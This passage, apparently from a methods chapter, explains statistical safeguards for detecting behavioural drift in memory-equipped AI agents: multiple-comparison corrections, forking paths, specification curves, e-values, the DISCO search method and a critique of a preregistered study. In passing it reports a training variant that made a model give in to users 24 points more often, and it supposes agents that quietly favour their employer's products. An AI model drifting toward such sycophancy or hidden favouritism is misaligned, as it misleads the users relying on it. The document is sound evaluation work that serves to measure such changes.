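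Sander Greenland and James Robins replied to Rothman in 1991. They accepted his advice for researchers who only want to report and interpret their data, and who give up the usual claims about long-run error rates. For researchers who must act on the results, they recommended adjustments that shrink estimates, much as a multilevel model does. Researchers studying drift can satisfy both sides by publishing all sixty unadjusted estimates with their intervals and correcting the tests behind any claim they highlight.

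### When a missed drift costs more than a false alarm

Safety researchers have another reason to resist strict corrections, because missing a dangerous change could do far more harm than investigating a harmless one. If a miss does harm C_M and a false alarm does harm C_F, they should investigate a measure whenever the probability that it has drifted exceeds C_F/(C_F + C_M). When a miss is twenty times as harmful as a false alarm, that threshold is 1/21, or about 5%.

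Suppose six of the sixty measures have drifted by half a standard deviation, and the study has forty agents per arm. The table assigns each false alarm a penalty of one.

| Threshold | Drifts missed | False alarms | Cost if a miss costs 20 | Cost if a miss costs 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 1.0 | 10.8 | 32 | 12 |
| 0.05 | 2.4 | 2.7 | 51 | 5.1 |
| 0.00083 (Bonferroni) | 5.3 | 0.05 | 106 | 5.3 |

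If missing real drift is twenty times as bad as a false alarm, a threshold of about 0.29 would minimise the expected loss, so even 0.20 is slightly too strict. If the two errors are equally bad, the best threshold would be about 0.016. The safety argument is therefore sound for deciding what to investigate, as long as false alarms do little harm. They do little harm if the team responds by reading some transcripts and testing a few more agents, but not if it wipes every agent's memory or withdraws a product. A team that receives eleven false alarms with every five real ones may also start to ignore all alarms.

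The argument doesn't justify publishing all sixteen flagged measures as drifts, because about two thirds of them would be false. A published claim needs a stricter threshold and new agents, since the flagged estimates are likely to be inflated. With 120 new agents per arm and a Bonferroni correction for the sixteen flagged measures, researchers would confirm about four of the six real drifts. They could find about five by running all 160 agents per arm at the start and correcting for sixty tests, so screening doesn't save agents. The advantage of screening is that the second round can use better probes, such as tasks in which an agent has to act on the value being measured.

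A safety screen also has to test for harmful changes. Mytsyk and colleagues used one-sided tests that could detect only improvements. One version of their training raised the rate at which a model gave in to users by 24 percentage points. They discuss that failure, but their tests could not flag it.

Correcting for multiple comparisons can hide a sign that a measure is flawed. Singh and colleagues included simple arithmetic as a control task, on which their score for unwritten reasoning should have been near zero. One model's score was significantly positive before correction (p = 0.046), but Holm's method raised the p-value to 0.461. They acknowledge that a non-significant result after correction does not show that the score is zero. For a control task, it is more cautious to act on the uncorrected p-value.

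## How can analysis choices create drift when only one test is reported?

A correction for multiple comparisons adjusts only for the tests that researchers ran, but the tests they would have run if the data had come out differently also raise the false-positive rate. Researchers can therefore report drift that didn't occur, even if they ran a single test and chose it in good faith.

### One test out of several possible ones

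Gelman and Loken (2013) describe in *The garden of forking paths* how researchers begin with a general hypothesis, look at the data, and then settle the details of the analysis in whatever way seems sensible. They calculate only one p-value, but with different data they would have made other, equally sensible choices and calculated a different one.

Suppose the researchers in the running example expect memory to change how often agents refuse requests. In each arm, half the agents write code and half handle customer service. Before testing anything, the researchers look at a chart of the average changes. If all the agents with memory seem to have changed, they compare the full arms. If only the coding agents changed, they test those, reasoning that coding leaves more detailed notes. If only the customer-service agents changed, they test those instead, reasoning that contact with the public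 matters. If the two groups changed in opposite directions, they test the difference between them.

All four results would fit the hypothesis. If memory has no effect, at least one of the four tests will be significant about 13% of the time. A researcher who follows the most striking pattern in the chart will usually pick a significant one, and the paper would still report it as one test at the 5% level.

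A p-value describes how often a procedure would give a result at least as extreme if the null hypothesis were true, so it already depends on data that never occurred. Gelman and Loken make this point in reply to the objection that it is unfair to judge researchers by analyses they never did. If researchers choose a test after looking at the chart, the calculation has to allow for the tests they would have chosen had the chart looked different.

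### How forking paths differ from p-hacking

In *Forking paths come from choices in data processing* (2018), a post on Gelman's blog, the economics student Michael Wiebe objects that forking paths are ordinary multiple testing, in which someone runs many regressions and reports the significant ones. Gelman and Loken call that practice "fishing", and others call it p-hacking. A p-hacker's computer would contain a record of the discarded tests. A researcher on a forking path runs only one test, so even a complete log would show just that test, and a Bonferroni correction would not change the result.

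Forking paths also differ from inventing a hypothesis after seeing the results, which psychologists call HARKing. A team is HARKing if it notices a fall in honesty scores and then writes an introduction that predicts the fall. With forking paths, the team may have written down its hypothesis years earlier, but a hypothesis such as "memory changes refusals" corresponds to many statistical hypotheses, and the data influenced which one the team tested.

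Gelman and Loken's clearest example is a study in which Beall and Tracy reported that women at peak fertility were three times as likely to wear red or pink. Beall and Tracy told critics that they had set out to test one specific hypothesis from earlier work. Gelman and Loken accept this, but point out that a pattern in red alone or pink alone would have supported the same theory. The choice of days was flexible too. Beall and Tracy compared days 6–14 of the menstrual cycle with all other days, while another team, publishing in the same journal in the same year, compared days 7–14 with days 17–25.

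Researchers without a preregistration could insist that they would have analysed any data in exactly the same way, but Gelman and Loken find this implausible because studies on the same topic make different choices. Researchers could instead accept that the analysis depended on the data and say that they simply reported what they found. Gelman and Loken have some sympathy with that answer, but the p-value then loses its usual meaning.

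Gelman and Loken say, however, that multiplicity matters much less when effects are large and measurements are precise. Imas and colleagues found a shift in attitudes after repetitive work that was about eight standard errors from zero. No plausible amount of forking would explain a shift that large, but it might explain a drift with a p-value of 0.03.

### How quickly false positives accumulate

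In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) measured how four common choices affect the false-positive rate. They generated 15,000 random samples with no real effect and 20 observations per condition, then counted how often at least one of the available analyses gave p < 0.05.

| Choice left open | Equivalent in a drift study | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| A: two outcomes correlated at 0.5, or their average | Security, conformity or both | 9.5% |
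| B: ten more observations per condition if the first test fails | Running a few more agents | 7.7% |
| C: adjusting for gender, or testing whether the effect depends on it | The same with type of work | 11.7% |
| D: three conditions, reporting any two or all three | Three memory systems | 12.6% |
| A and B | | 14.4% |
| A, B and C | | 30.9% |
| All four | | 60.7% |

A stricter threshold is not enough, because 21.5% of samples still gave p < 0.01 when all four choices were open. Repeated checking also inflates the false-positive rate. A researcher who starts with ten observations per condition, tests after each new observation, and stops at significance or at fifty per condition will find a false effect 22% of the time.

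These figures apply to a researcher who finds a significant analysis whenever one exists. Someone who looks at the data and runs a single test will sometimes choose one that isn't significant when another would have been, so their false-positive rate will usually lie between 5% and the figure in the table. Simmons and colleagues attribute both practices to ambiguity about the right analysis combined with the wish for a significant result, without assuming bad intent.

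To show how flexible analysis can produce a false finding, "False-Positive Psychology" reports a real experiment in which listening to the Beatles song "When I'm Sixty-Four" appeared to make students almost a year and a half younger (p = 0.040). The paper's first account of the experiment is accurate but mentions only 20 students, two songs and an adjustment for the father's age. The full account includes 34 students, a third song, about a dozen other questions and a check of the results after roughly every ten participants. Without the adjustment, the p-value was 0.33.

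### Ten forks in the running example

Researchers make more choices in a drift study than in a psychology experiment because they also build the subjects. The table lists the choices behind one claim, that memory changed how often agents refuse requests, from selecting the model to running the final test.

| Fork | Defensible options | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The version in use at the start, or the newest | 2 |
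| Memory system | Task summaries, full transcripts or a list of facts | 3 |
| Prompt wording | Three versions of the agents' standing instructions | 3 |
| Baseline window | One round of testing, or the average of two | 2 |
| Checkpoint | Week 1, 2, 3 or 4 | 4 |
| Failed runs | Keep or exclude agents that crashed | 2 |
| Coding of refusals | Count empty replies as refusals, as non-refusals or as missing | 3 |
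| Judge model | Either of two AI graders | 2 |
| Distance metric | Change in the refusal rate, change in the odds of refusal, or share of answers that changed | 3 |
| Statistical test | A t-test on changes, or a regression that adjusts for baseline | 2 |

Some analysis choices can reverse a result. Suppose an agent refuses 70 of 100 requests at baseline. Four weeks later it refuses 60, helps with 25 and returns an empty reply to 15. If the researchers count the empty replies as refusals, the refusal rate has risen to 75%. If they count them as non-refusals, it has fallen to 60%. If they leave them out, the rate is 60 out of 85, or 71%, almost the same as at baseline. A researcher who expected refusals to fall could easily argue that an empty reply isn't a refusal, and one who expected them to rise could argue that the agent didn't help.

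Excluding failed runs can create a difference that collecting more data would not remove. If the most cautious agents write the longest notes, and long notes cause crashes, dropping the crashed runs removes cautious agents from the memory arm only. The remaining agents will seem to have become less cautious.

Other analysis choices raise the false-positive rate less. Simmons and colleagues mention the choice between subtracting the baseline score and adjusting for it in a regression. If baseline and final scores have a correlation of 0.5, the two tests will usually agree, but a researcher who can report whichever one is significant has a false-positive rate of about 7% instead of 5%.

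### Why 10,368 specifications are not 10,368 tests

A specification is one complete set of choices, from model to statistical test. Multiplying the options in the table gives 2 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 4 × 2 × 3 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 10,368 specifications for a single claim. With only two options for each choice, there would still be 1,024.

If memory had no effect and each specification had a 5% false-positive rate, about 518 specifications would falsely show drift on average. Some repetitions of the study would produce many more false positives than others, because most of the specifications share data. The last seven forks produce 576 ways of analysing the same eighty agents. If those agents differ by chance, the difference will appear under both graders and both tests.

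Overlap among the analyses reduces the risk but does not remove it. If every pair of the 576 test statistics had a correlation of 0.9, at least one would be significant about 30% of the time. Even at a correlation of 0.99, the figure would be about 10%.

The first three forks are different because each of their 18 combinations requires new agents, which produce new chance differences. A team that tried all 18 with one fixed analysis would have a 60% chance of finding at least one false drift. If the team could also choose among 576 closely related analyses for each combination, the chance would be over 99%.

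A Bonferroni correction for every specification would require a p-value below 0.000005, which is far stricter than necessary when the tests overlap so much. Simmons and colleagues reject such corrections because nobody can list all the choices a researcher might have made, and deciding how many to count would itself be a flexible choice.

### Vaccaro's taxonomy and the anchoring simulation

*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) lists 31 such degrees of freedom in seven categories: the choice of agent, its tools and environment, the prompt, the experimental design, the processing of responses, the analysis and the reporting. The list includes memory settings, since researchers might switch memory on or off, or clear it between trials, depending on which gives the better result. It also includes several choices missing from the ten forks above, such as how many tokens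 an agent may use and whether to repeat a failed request. If a team retries refusals but accepts every other answer the first time, the measured refusal rate will fall even though the agent hasn't changed.

Vaccaro then tested how much such choices affect results on anchoring, the tendency of an irrelevant number to pull people's estimates towards it. The simulation covered 2,430 specifications, combining nine models, three system prompts, three distances between the anchor and the answer, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers. On the anchoring index, zero means no anchoring, and people typically score 0.3 to 0.6. Results ranged from strongly negative, where estimates moved away from the anchor, to above 1.0.

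A researcher could therefore have reported human-like anchoring, no anchoring or reverse anchoring. Vaccaro warns that even reporting the effect in three models may create an "illusion of robustness". There are 84 ways to choose three models from nine, and readers would not know how many of the other six gave different results.

Some of this spread may reflect real differences in anchoring between models and between questions, rather than arbitrary choices. Random variation in the answers probably adds to it. Vaccaro calls the exercise illustrative and draws no conclusion about whether language models anchor.

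Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, used language models to simulate 85 survey respondents in 252 configurations, varying the model, its randomness or reasoning setting, the personal details in the prompt and how the questions were presented. The correlation between belief in a just world and racial preference was 0.26 among the real respondents, but ranged from −0.40 to 0.78 in the simulations.

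With 85 respondents, the standard error of a correlation from sampling alone is only about 0.11, so chance can't explain that range. The range was the same among the 31 usable configurations run at temperature zero, where a model's answers vary least. Single comparisons are less reliable. For one GPT-3.5 configuration, the correlations at temperatures of 0, 0.5, 1 and 1.5 were 0.17, 0.00, 0.24 and −0.18, which looks more like noise than a steady effect of temperature.

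Cummins also repeatedly split the real respondents into two halves and checked whether each simulation configuration predicted one half's correlation better than the other half did. On average, 45.4% of configurations did, but at least one did in 99.7% of splits. Someone free to choose the configuration after seeing the results could almost always report that the simulation outperformed a second human sample.

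### Running every specification

One response to forking paths is a multiverse analysis, which repeats the analysis for every combination of defensible choices and reports all the results. In a guide to the method, Short et al. (2026) observe that researchers can often defend such choices but rarely have a strong theoretical reason for them.

Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2015), in *Specification Curve*, propose that researchers list the specifications they consider valid and not redundant, estimate the effect under each, and then display and test the results. A chart shows the estimates from lowest to highest, with the significant ones marked. Below each estimate, a column of dots shows which analysis choices produced it.

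A reader of the chart first checks how much of the curve lies on one side of zero, then whether the dots for any option bunch at one end. If all the large falls in refusals sat above the dots for one AI grader, and the other grader's estimates were near zero, the finding would depend on the grader. The choice of grader would hardly matter if the dots for both were scattered along the whole curve.

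Simonsohn and colleagues applied the method to a claim that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people. They found 1,728 reasonable specifications, whose estimates ranged from one fewer death to twelve more. Most estimates were in the claimed direction, but only 37 were statistically significant.

Because the specifications overlap, researchers can't judge that count as if it came from 1,728 separate tests. Simonsohn and colleagues shuffled the names among the hurricanes 500 times and reran every specification each time. In 425 of the shuffles, at least 37 specifications were significant, so the p-value for the whole curve was 0.85. The same method supported a finding that job applicants with distinctively Black names received fewer replies, with 85 of 90 specifications significant and a p-value below 0.002.

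In a drift study, researchers would shuffle whole agents between the arms and rerun all 576 analyses after each shuffle. If they had tested several models or memory systems, they would shuffle agents only within each of those experiments.

### The specifications are also a choice

A specification curve reports a set of analyses instead of one, but the researcher still chooses the set. Simonsohn and colleagues accept that different experts will choose different sets. Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman, in *What's a multiverse good for anyway?*, describe a case where this happened. Orben and Przybylski used specification curves on three sets of survey data and concluded that digital technology had at most a small association with teenagers' well-being. Twenge and colleagues built their own curve from the same data and found a substantial negative association between social media and girls' mental health.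 The teams disagreed partly because they asked different questions, since one studied technology in general and the other studied social media use among girls.

Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021), in *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse*, ask what happens when researchers wrongly treat a choice as arbitrary. The ten forks provide an example. The third distance metric, the share of answers that changed, can't detect any drift, even a complete loss of refusals, on requests that an agent refuses half the time at baseline. If the loss occurred only in the fourth week, the first three checkpoints would correctly show nothing. Only two of the three metrics and one of the four checkpoints could reveal the loss, so five out of six specifications would miss it.

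The share of specifications that agree in such a curve depends on how many of each kind the researchers included. A team could make any drift look fragile by adding ten more insensitive metrics, and a reader might take the resulting curve as strong evidence against drift. Hall and colleagues warn of this "illusion of probability", the tendency to treat the most frequent result as the most likely to be true, in a 2022 survey of multiverse charts cited by Rohrer and colleagues.

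Drift that appears in every specification can still be false. If the agents with memory always have longer prompts than the reference arm, and prompt length affects refusals, all 10,368 specifications could show a difference caused by prompt length.

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by separating choices that change the question from choices that only change how they answer it. Measuring drift at week 1 and at week 4 answers different questions, as does measuring it with two different memory systems, so each needs its own curve. The strict and lenient definitions of drift that Atif and colleagues used also need separate curves. The two AI graders and the two statistical tests belong in one curve, provided that both graders are accurate enough to use. Researchers should leave out an insensitive metric, and they need to decide this before they see which specifications show drift.

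## Can an open-ended search for unexpected changes be reliable?

A battery can detect only the changes its designers thought of. The sixty measures in the running example would miss an agent that had started to favour its employer's products, or to give shorter answers to customers who write in French. Nobody can list every possible change in advance, so researchers also need to explore, by reading transcripts, trying unusual questions and looking for patterns. But this kind of search involves far more comparisons than a battery, and nobody counts them, so researchers can't correct for their number. They can still get reliable results if they test whatever they find on data they didn't use in the search.

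### Searching in some agents and testing in others

The simplest safeguard is to use two sets of agents. Researchers explore the first set freely and write down a shortlist of specific hypotheses, then test the shortlist in a second set that nobody has examined. The new agents don't share the chance differences that made a pattern stand out in the old ones, so researchers need to correct only for the hypotheses on the shortlist, however many ideas they tried while exploring. With five hypotheses, the Bonferroni threshold is 0.01. At that threshold, about 95 new agents per arm would give an 80% chance of detecting a given drift of half a standard deviation. Testing all sixty measures would require 143 per arm for the same chance.

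Researchers could divide the existing agents between the two stages, but with twenty agents per arm left for the second stage, the chance of detecting such a drift falls from 60% to 34%, even if the shortlist has only one hypothesis.

Keeping all eighty agents in both stages and splitting their responses instead would not work, because any chance difference between the agents in the two arms would appear in both halves. With fifty responses per agent and the earlier correlation of 0.2 between responses from the same agent, the averages of an agent's first 25 and last 25 responses would have a correlation of 0.86. If memory had no effect but the arms happened to differ significantly in the first half of the responses, the second half would falsely confirm the difference a little over half the time, compared with 2.5% of the time for new agents.

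### How often automated searches are wrong

Researchers can also have an AI model do the exploring. In *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Google DeepMind, November 2026), Madras, Wang and colleagues call this task behaviour discovery. They distinguish an example, such as a transcript in which an agent is rude to a customer, from a pattern, such as the claim that an agent is rude in more than 10% of refund requests. Researchers can test that claim with new requests. One pattern they found and reproduced, which researchers would probably not have thought to include in a test battery, is that Gemini 3.1 Flash Image draws orange cats more often when the prompt describes a gentle cat than when it describes an aggressive one.

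Madras and colleagues compared five search strategies on text and image tasks, such as finding dishes for which a model writes longer recipes in French than in English. The simplest strategy was to ask the model to describe its own behaviour. The most adaptive used a second AI model that kept a research log and chose each batch of questions based on earlier answers. None of the strategies included a significance test.

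The researchers then tried to reproduce every reported pattern with 100 new queries. About half of false patterns should give a p-value above 0.5, and real patterns rarely should, so doubling the share of p-values above 0.5 estimates the false discovery rate. Averaged over tasks, the estimated rate ranged from about 0.4 to 0.95, depending on the strategy. For single tasks, it ranged from 0.08 to 1.00.

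On the text tasks, asking the model about itself worked worst, producing 7.5 patterns per run, of which about one was reproducible. In one image task, a model predicted that it would often fail to complete the mirror image of a complicated pattern, but then succeeded 99 times out of 100. Drift researchers who ask an agent how it has changed should therefore treat its answer as a source of hypotheses, not as evidence.

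### Measuring evidence with e-values

Madras and colleagues make these searches more reliable with e-values. An e-value is a non-negative measure of evidence against a null hypothesis, and its expected value is at most 1 when that hypothesis is true. It can be thought of as the money a researcher has left after starting with $1 and betting against the null hypothesis at fair odds. If the null hypothesis is true, the researcher can't expect a profit, and the chance of ending up with $20 or more is at most one in twenty.

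A p-to-e calibrator converts a p-value into an e-value. The calibrator that Madras and colleagues use comes from Vovk and Wang's *E-values* (2019):

e = κ × p^(κ − 1)

Here κ is a number between 0 and 1 that the researchers fix in advance. If the null hypothesis is true and every p-value between 0 and 1 is equally likely, the formula's average value is exactly 1. With κ = 0.5, the formula becomes 0.5/√p. A p-value of 0.01 then gives an e-value of 5, and a p-value of 0.25 gives an e-value of 1, which is no evidence either way.

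Converting a p-value into an e-value loses evidence. In an example from Ramdas and Wang's *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024), a different calibrator turns a p-value of 0.01 into an e-value of 9, which converts back to a p-value of 0.11.

In return, researchers can combine evidence by multiplying e-values. If three batches of new responses give p-values of 0.05, 0.02 and 0.01, the e-values are about 2.2, 3.5 and 5, and their product is about 40. The researchers may look at the result after every batch and decide whether to continue, which would inflate the false-positive rate if they used p-values. E-values allow this because no strategy for continuing or stopping makes a fair bet profitable on average. But the bet has to be fair at every step, so each new e-value must average at most 1 given everything that happened before it.

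### The e-BH rule

*False discovery rate control with e-values* (Wang and Ramdas, 2020) adapts the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure to e-values. The adapted procedure, e-BH, ranks the e-values of K hypotheses from largest to smallest. For a target false discovery rate of α, the threshold at rank k is K/(kα). Researchers find the smallest e-value that reaches its threshold, then count that result and every one ranked above it as discoveries.

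Suppose a search produces 20 hypotheses about how memory has changed an agent, and the target error rate is 10%. The four largest e-values are 400, 150, 90 and 30, and the rest are near 1.

| Rank | e-value | Threshold | Reaches it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 200 | Yes |
| 2 | 150 | 100 | Yes |
| 3 | 90 | 66.7 | Yes |
| 4 | 30 | 50 | No |
| 5 | about 1 | 40 | No |

The thresholds continue to fall, but only to 10 at rank 20, so none of the remaining e-values reaches its threshold. The researchers keep three hypotheses.

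To prove this, note that if the researchers keep R hypotheses, each has an e-value of at least K/(αR), so 1/R is at most α/K times that e-value. Each false hypothesis they keep adds 1/R to the share of false findings. The share is therefore at most α/K times the sum of the e-values of all the false hypotheses. There are at most K false hypotheses, and the e-value of each averages at most 1, so the share averages at most α.

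This argument holds however the hypotheses are related, because the average of a sum equals the sum of the averages even when the quantities are correlated. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure for p-values is not guaranteed to work for every kind of dependence between hypotheses.

E-values also let researchers highlight part of a list. According to *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022), the guarantee holds for any set of S hypotheses whose e-values all exceed K/(Sα), even if the researchers choose the set afterwards. In the example, they could highlight the hypothesis with an e-value of 400 by itself, because it exceeds 200, the threshold for a single hypothesis, but they couldn't do the same with the one at 90.

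Converting p-values to e-values reduces power. With κ = 0.5, a test would need a p-value of about 0.000006 to reach an e-value of 200, while the strictest Benjamini-Hochberg threshold for 20 tests at the 10% level is 0.005. A κ of 0.2 would relax the requirement to about 0.0002. Wang and Ramdas acknowledge that e-BH will usually be no more powerful than Benjamini-Hochberg when the e-values are converted from p-values. Benjamini-Hochberg is the better choice for a shortlist that researchers test once in new agents.

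Madras and colleagues added e-BH to the five search strategies, using half of each query budget for the search and half to test the results with new queries. On the text tasks, this cut the average false discovery rates to 2% or less. On the image tasks, some rates stayed above the 10% target, reaching 29% in one case, possibly because some hypotheses were too vague to test consistently. The number of true discoveries fell by 36% on average. The strict thresholds explain only part of that loss, because each strategy also had half as many queries for its search.

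### How DISCO works

A fixed split between searching and testing is inefficient when some patterns are obvious after one batch and others need several. Madras and colleagues therefore developed DISCO, which alternates between the two:

1. An AI model proposes a new hypothesis or returns to an earlier one.
2. If the hypothesis is new, a second AI model, working in a fresh context, fixes the statistical test and the baseline before anyone generates a query.
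3. A separate call to an AI model writes a batch of new queries for that hypothesis, without seeing any earlier answers.
4. The target model answers, an automated grader scores the answers, and the test gives a p-value.
5. DISCO converts the p-value into an e-value and multiplies it into the hypothesis's running total.
6. DISCO stops testing a hypothesis when its total reaches 50, when it has had three batches, or when the total falls below 0.99.
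7. When the query budget runs out, DISCO applies e-BH to all the totals.

DISCO's last step uses the number of hypotheses it actually tested. Ordinary e-BH requires researchers to fix this number beforehand, so they have to assume the maximum. With 900 queries in batches of 30, the maximum is 30 hypotheses, and the top threshold at a 10% target is 300. If the search tests only 15, DISCO can use a threshold of about 150.

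Using the actual number can lower the thresholds just when a false hypothesis has a high total. If a false hypothesis looks promising by luck, the AI model may keep returning to it and propose fewer new ones, which keeps K small. To limit this, DISCO gives the model that chooses hypotheses only a rough label for each total, such as "moderate evidence", and none of the target model's answers. The researchers then simulate how much the remaining information could matter and adjust the target to allow for it. The guarantee holds as long as no false hypothesis reaches a total of 50, which should be true in about 97% of runs.

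The table gives averages per run at a target of 10%. A true discovery is a pattern that gave a p-value of 0.05 or less when the researchers tried to reproduce it.

| Method | True discoveries, text | False discovery rate, text | True discoveries, images | False discovery rate, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research log, no test | 4.0 | 27% | 3.5 | 53% |
| Research log with e-BH | 3.0 | 2% | 2.4 | 10% |
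| Adaptive testing with K fixed at its maximum | 4.4 | 1% | 4.1 | 0% |
| DISCO | 7.1 | 0% | 6.9 | 1% |
| Adaptive testing, accepting any total above 10 | 7.9 | 1% | 5.9 | 1% |

DISCO found more real patterns than the research log without any test. Hiding the answers did not seem to hurt the search. On the text tasks, the version of DISCO that hid them made 8.9 true discoveries, compared with 5.3 for the version that showed them. The DISCO row averages the two versions.

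The method in the last row accepts each hypothesis separately and doesn't control the false discovery rate, yet it did about as well as DISCO, so DISCO's extra machinery may have contributed little here. This is probably because the AI models often guessed right, which left few false hypotheses to accept. In a simulation where real patterns were rare, the same method exceeded its target, but DISCO did not. A drift study could easily resemble that simulation, since memory may change only a few of the many things a search would examine.

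The attempts to reproduce patterns also used the same AI models as the search. A pattern could be reproduced only because the questions in both stages were phrased the same way, and Madras and colleagues leave open whether their findings carry over to other prompts.

### When the agent remembers the questions

All these experiments used models that don't change between queries. DISCO assumes memoryless sampling, which means that the distribution of each output depends only on the current input. An agent that remembers the researchers' questions violates this assumption.

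Suppose the hypothesis is that an agent favours one supplier over an equally good rival. The agent actually has no preference, and picks one at random the first time someone asks. It then stores a note of its choice and follows the note in the next 19 queries. If it happened to pick the supplier in the hypothesis, the result is 20 choices out of 20. A test that assumes independent answers gives a p-value of about one in a million, which the calibrator with κ = 0.5 turns into an e-value of 512. That is above the top threshold of 200, even though all 20 answers depend on a single random choice.

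Memory can also carry information from one hypothesis to another. Wang, Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025), in *Anytime-valid FDR control with the stopped e-BH procedure*, illustrate the problem with a gambler who stakes half of their money on heads at each toss of a fair coin, so heads multiplies it by 1.5 and tails by 0.5. After the first toss, a second data stream reveals the next result, and the gambler bets again only if it will be heads. The gambler's money is then equally likely to be multiplied by 2.25, 1.5, 0.75 or 0.5, which average 1.25 instead of 1. In a drift study, an agent's answers about security could similarly reveal a stored note that will shape its next answers about conformity.

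Their paper partly solves this by replacing the highest total so far, M, with a smaller number such as √M − 1. This protects against stopping based on outside information, but it reduces a total of 400 to 19. It also requires each hypothesis's own bets to be fair, so it doesn't help in the supplier example, where the agent's memory invalidates the e-value itself.

A better solution is to stop the agent from remembering the questions. Researchers can save its complete state, put each question to a separate copy and then discard the copy, as Ding, Yu and colleagues do in *ContextEcho* (2026) with long coding sessions. Every copy then starts from the same state, and the original continues its work undisturbed. The saved state has to include the agent's notes and files, and the copies must not write to any storage they share. The company that runs the model could still update it between batches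 of questions.

### Why a thousand copies are still one agent

Copies of a saved state make DISCO's assumption plausible, but only for claims about that state. If most of the 0.40-point standard deviation in security changes reflects real differences between agents, nearly a third of agents will differ from the average by more than 0.40 points regardless of memory's effect. Researchers who questioned a thousand copies of one such agent would measure its difference very precisely and could correctly report it under e-BH. But they couldn't attribute the difference to memory, just as they couldn't if they tested forty agents given the same history.

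Even the claim that one agent has changed unusually needs other agents for comparison. If its change is larger than that of all forty reference agents, its p-value is 1/41, or 0.024, the smallest this ranking can give. The calibrator with κ = 0.5 converts that into an e-value of 3.2. Perets and Mannor (2026), in *Finite Resources False Discovery Rate Control in Structured Hypothesis Spaces*, cite guidelines calling for about 10,000 reference samples per hypothesis when testing 1,000 hypotheses at a 5% false discovery rate. Their method needs fewer because related hypotheses share information, which could suit a battery of overlapping measures. One of their two decision rules keeps its guarantee even if the researchers are wrong about which hypotheses are related, though it has less power than the other when they are right.

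A claim about memory in general would require new agents in every batch. If the same eighty agents answered each time, a chance difference between the arms would recur in every batch, and multiplying the e-values would count it as new evidence each time. Eighty agents would provide only four batches of twenty, with ten from each arm, while the DeepMind experiments allowed 8 to 30 batches. Each agent would also have to complete four weeks of work before answering.

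A more practical design therefore uses DISCO for exploration and new agents for confirmation. Researchers could save the final states of a few agents from each arm, search copies for differences, and write down the handful of patterns that recur in several agents with memory but not in the reference agents. They would then run both arms again with new agents, each building up its own history, and give every agent one score per pattern. Because each pattern is tested only once at this stage, a Holm or Benjamini-Hochberg correction across the shortlist is enough.

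## What have preregistered agent studies committed to, and did the plans hold?

A second round of testing confirms a finding only if the researchers fixed their hypotheses and analysis before they saw the new data. Several agent studies from 2026 describe their plans in enough detail to compare with their results. The researchers mostly did what they had planned, and they disclosed most of the exceptions. The bigger weakness was that the plans registered criteria that a result could meet without supporting the conclusion.

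### A rule that a fully restored agent could pass

Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, asked whether an agent returns to its old behaviour when someone undoes a change to its self-description, the part of the prompt that tells it what kind of agent it is. A pilot study gave GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 ten tasks in operational security, such as deciding when to disclose a data breach. Each model did each task three times under four conditions, which produced 240 responses:

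- In the control condition, the self-description told the agent to acknowledge uncertainty.
- In the edit-only condition, it told the agent to be direct and avoid excessive caveats.
- In the edit-plus-memory condition, the agent had the edited self-description and 50 notes in its prompt.
- In the reverted condition, the agent had the original self-description but kept the notes.

Tallam used two metrics, edit distance and embedding distance, to measure how far each response was from the control response to the same task. Edit distance is the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into the other, divided by the length of the longer text. Embedding distance compares numerical representations of the texts' meanings. The residual-drift ratio is the distance for the reverted response divided by the distance for the edit-plus-memory response. A ratio of 0 would mean that undoing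 the edit fully restored the original behaviour, and a ratio of 1 would mean that undoing it restored none of that behaviour. The registered rule required the lower limit of the ratio's 95% confidence interval to exceed 0.30 on at least one metric in both models.

| Model and metric | Edit only | Edit plus memory | Reverted | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, edit distance | 0.774 | 0.829 | 0.759 | 0.917 (0.896 to 0.939) |
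| GPT-4o mini, embedding distance | 0.153 | 0.196 | 0.149 | 0.784 (0.719 to 0.849) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, edit distance | 0.732 | 0.754 | 0.717 | 0.954 (0.938 to 0.971) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, embedding distance | 0.130 | 0.184 | 0.145 | 0.796 (0.744 to 0.854) |

All four ratios passed easily. The intervals treat the 30 pairs of responses behind each ratio as independent, although each task contributed three. Even if those three were perfectly correlated, the lowest limit would still be about 0.67, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

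Tallam compared the control with itself, which set its drift to zero. A model that answers the same question twice usually words its answer differently, so the true noise floor is probably above zero. Suppose two control responses to the same task typically had an embedding distance of 0.10. A fully restored GPT-4o mini would then have a ratio of about 0.10/0.196 = 0.51 and would pass. Both models would probably pass with a floor slightly above 0.06. The pilot's data could provide an estimate of the floor, because each model answered every task three times under the control condition.

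Response length also affected the edit distances. GPT-4o mini's responses averaged 1,580 characters in the control condition, 318 with the edit and the notes, and 575 after the edit was undone. Cutting a response from 1,580 characters to 318 means deleting at least 80% of it, so length alone accounts for most of the edit distance of 0.829. Tallam acknowledges this and gives more weight to the embedding results, arguing that they don't depend on length. But the embedding metric's formula ignores only the length of the numerical vector. A response a third as long covers fewer points, which could easily change its embedding.

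The most serious problem is that the 50 notes in the agent's memory were the same whichever self-description it had. Tallam had written them in advance as short technical questions and answers. The reverted prompt was therefore identical to one whose self-description had never been edited, so it could not carry any trace of the edit. Tallam concludes that we can't tell from the pilot whether memory carried the edit forward or the models reacted to a different prompt, but with fixed notes only the second explanation is possible. The pilot shows that 50 short questions and answers in a prompt change a model's responses, but not that an experience had a lasting effect.

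An earlier experiment in the same paper, with no registered rule, came closer to testing this because the agent decided which of its conversations to store. After the edit was undone, GPT-4.1 mini kept 68% of its shift towards decisive answers, as rated by another model. But the users in those conversations had asked for speed and confidence, so the agent may just have been following remembered requests. Separating the two explanations would require another group of agents that talked to the same users but never had the edited self-description.

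### The written rule and the script

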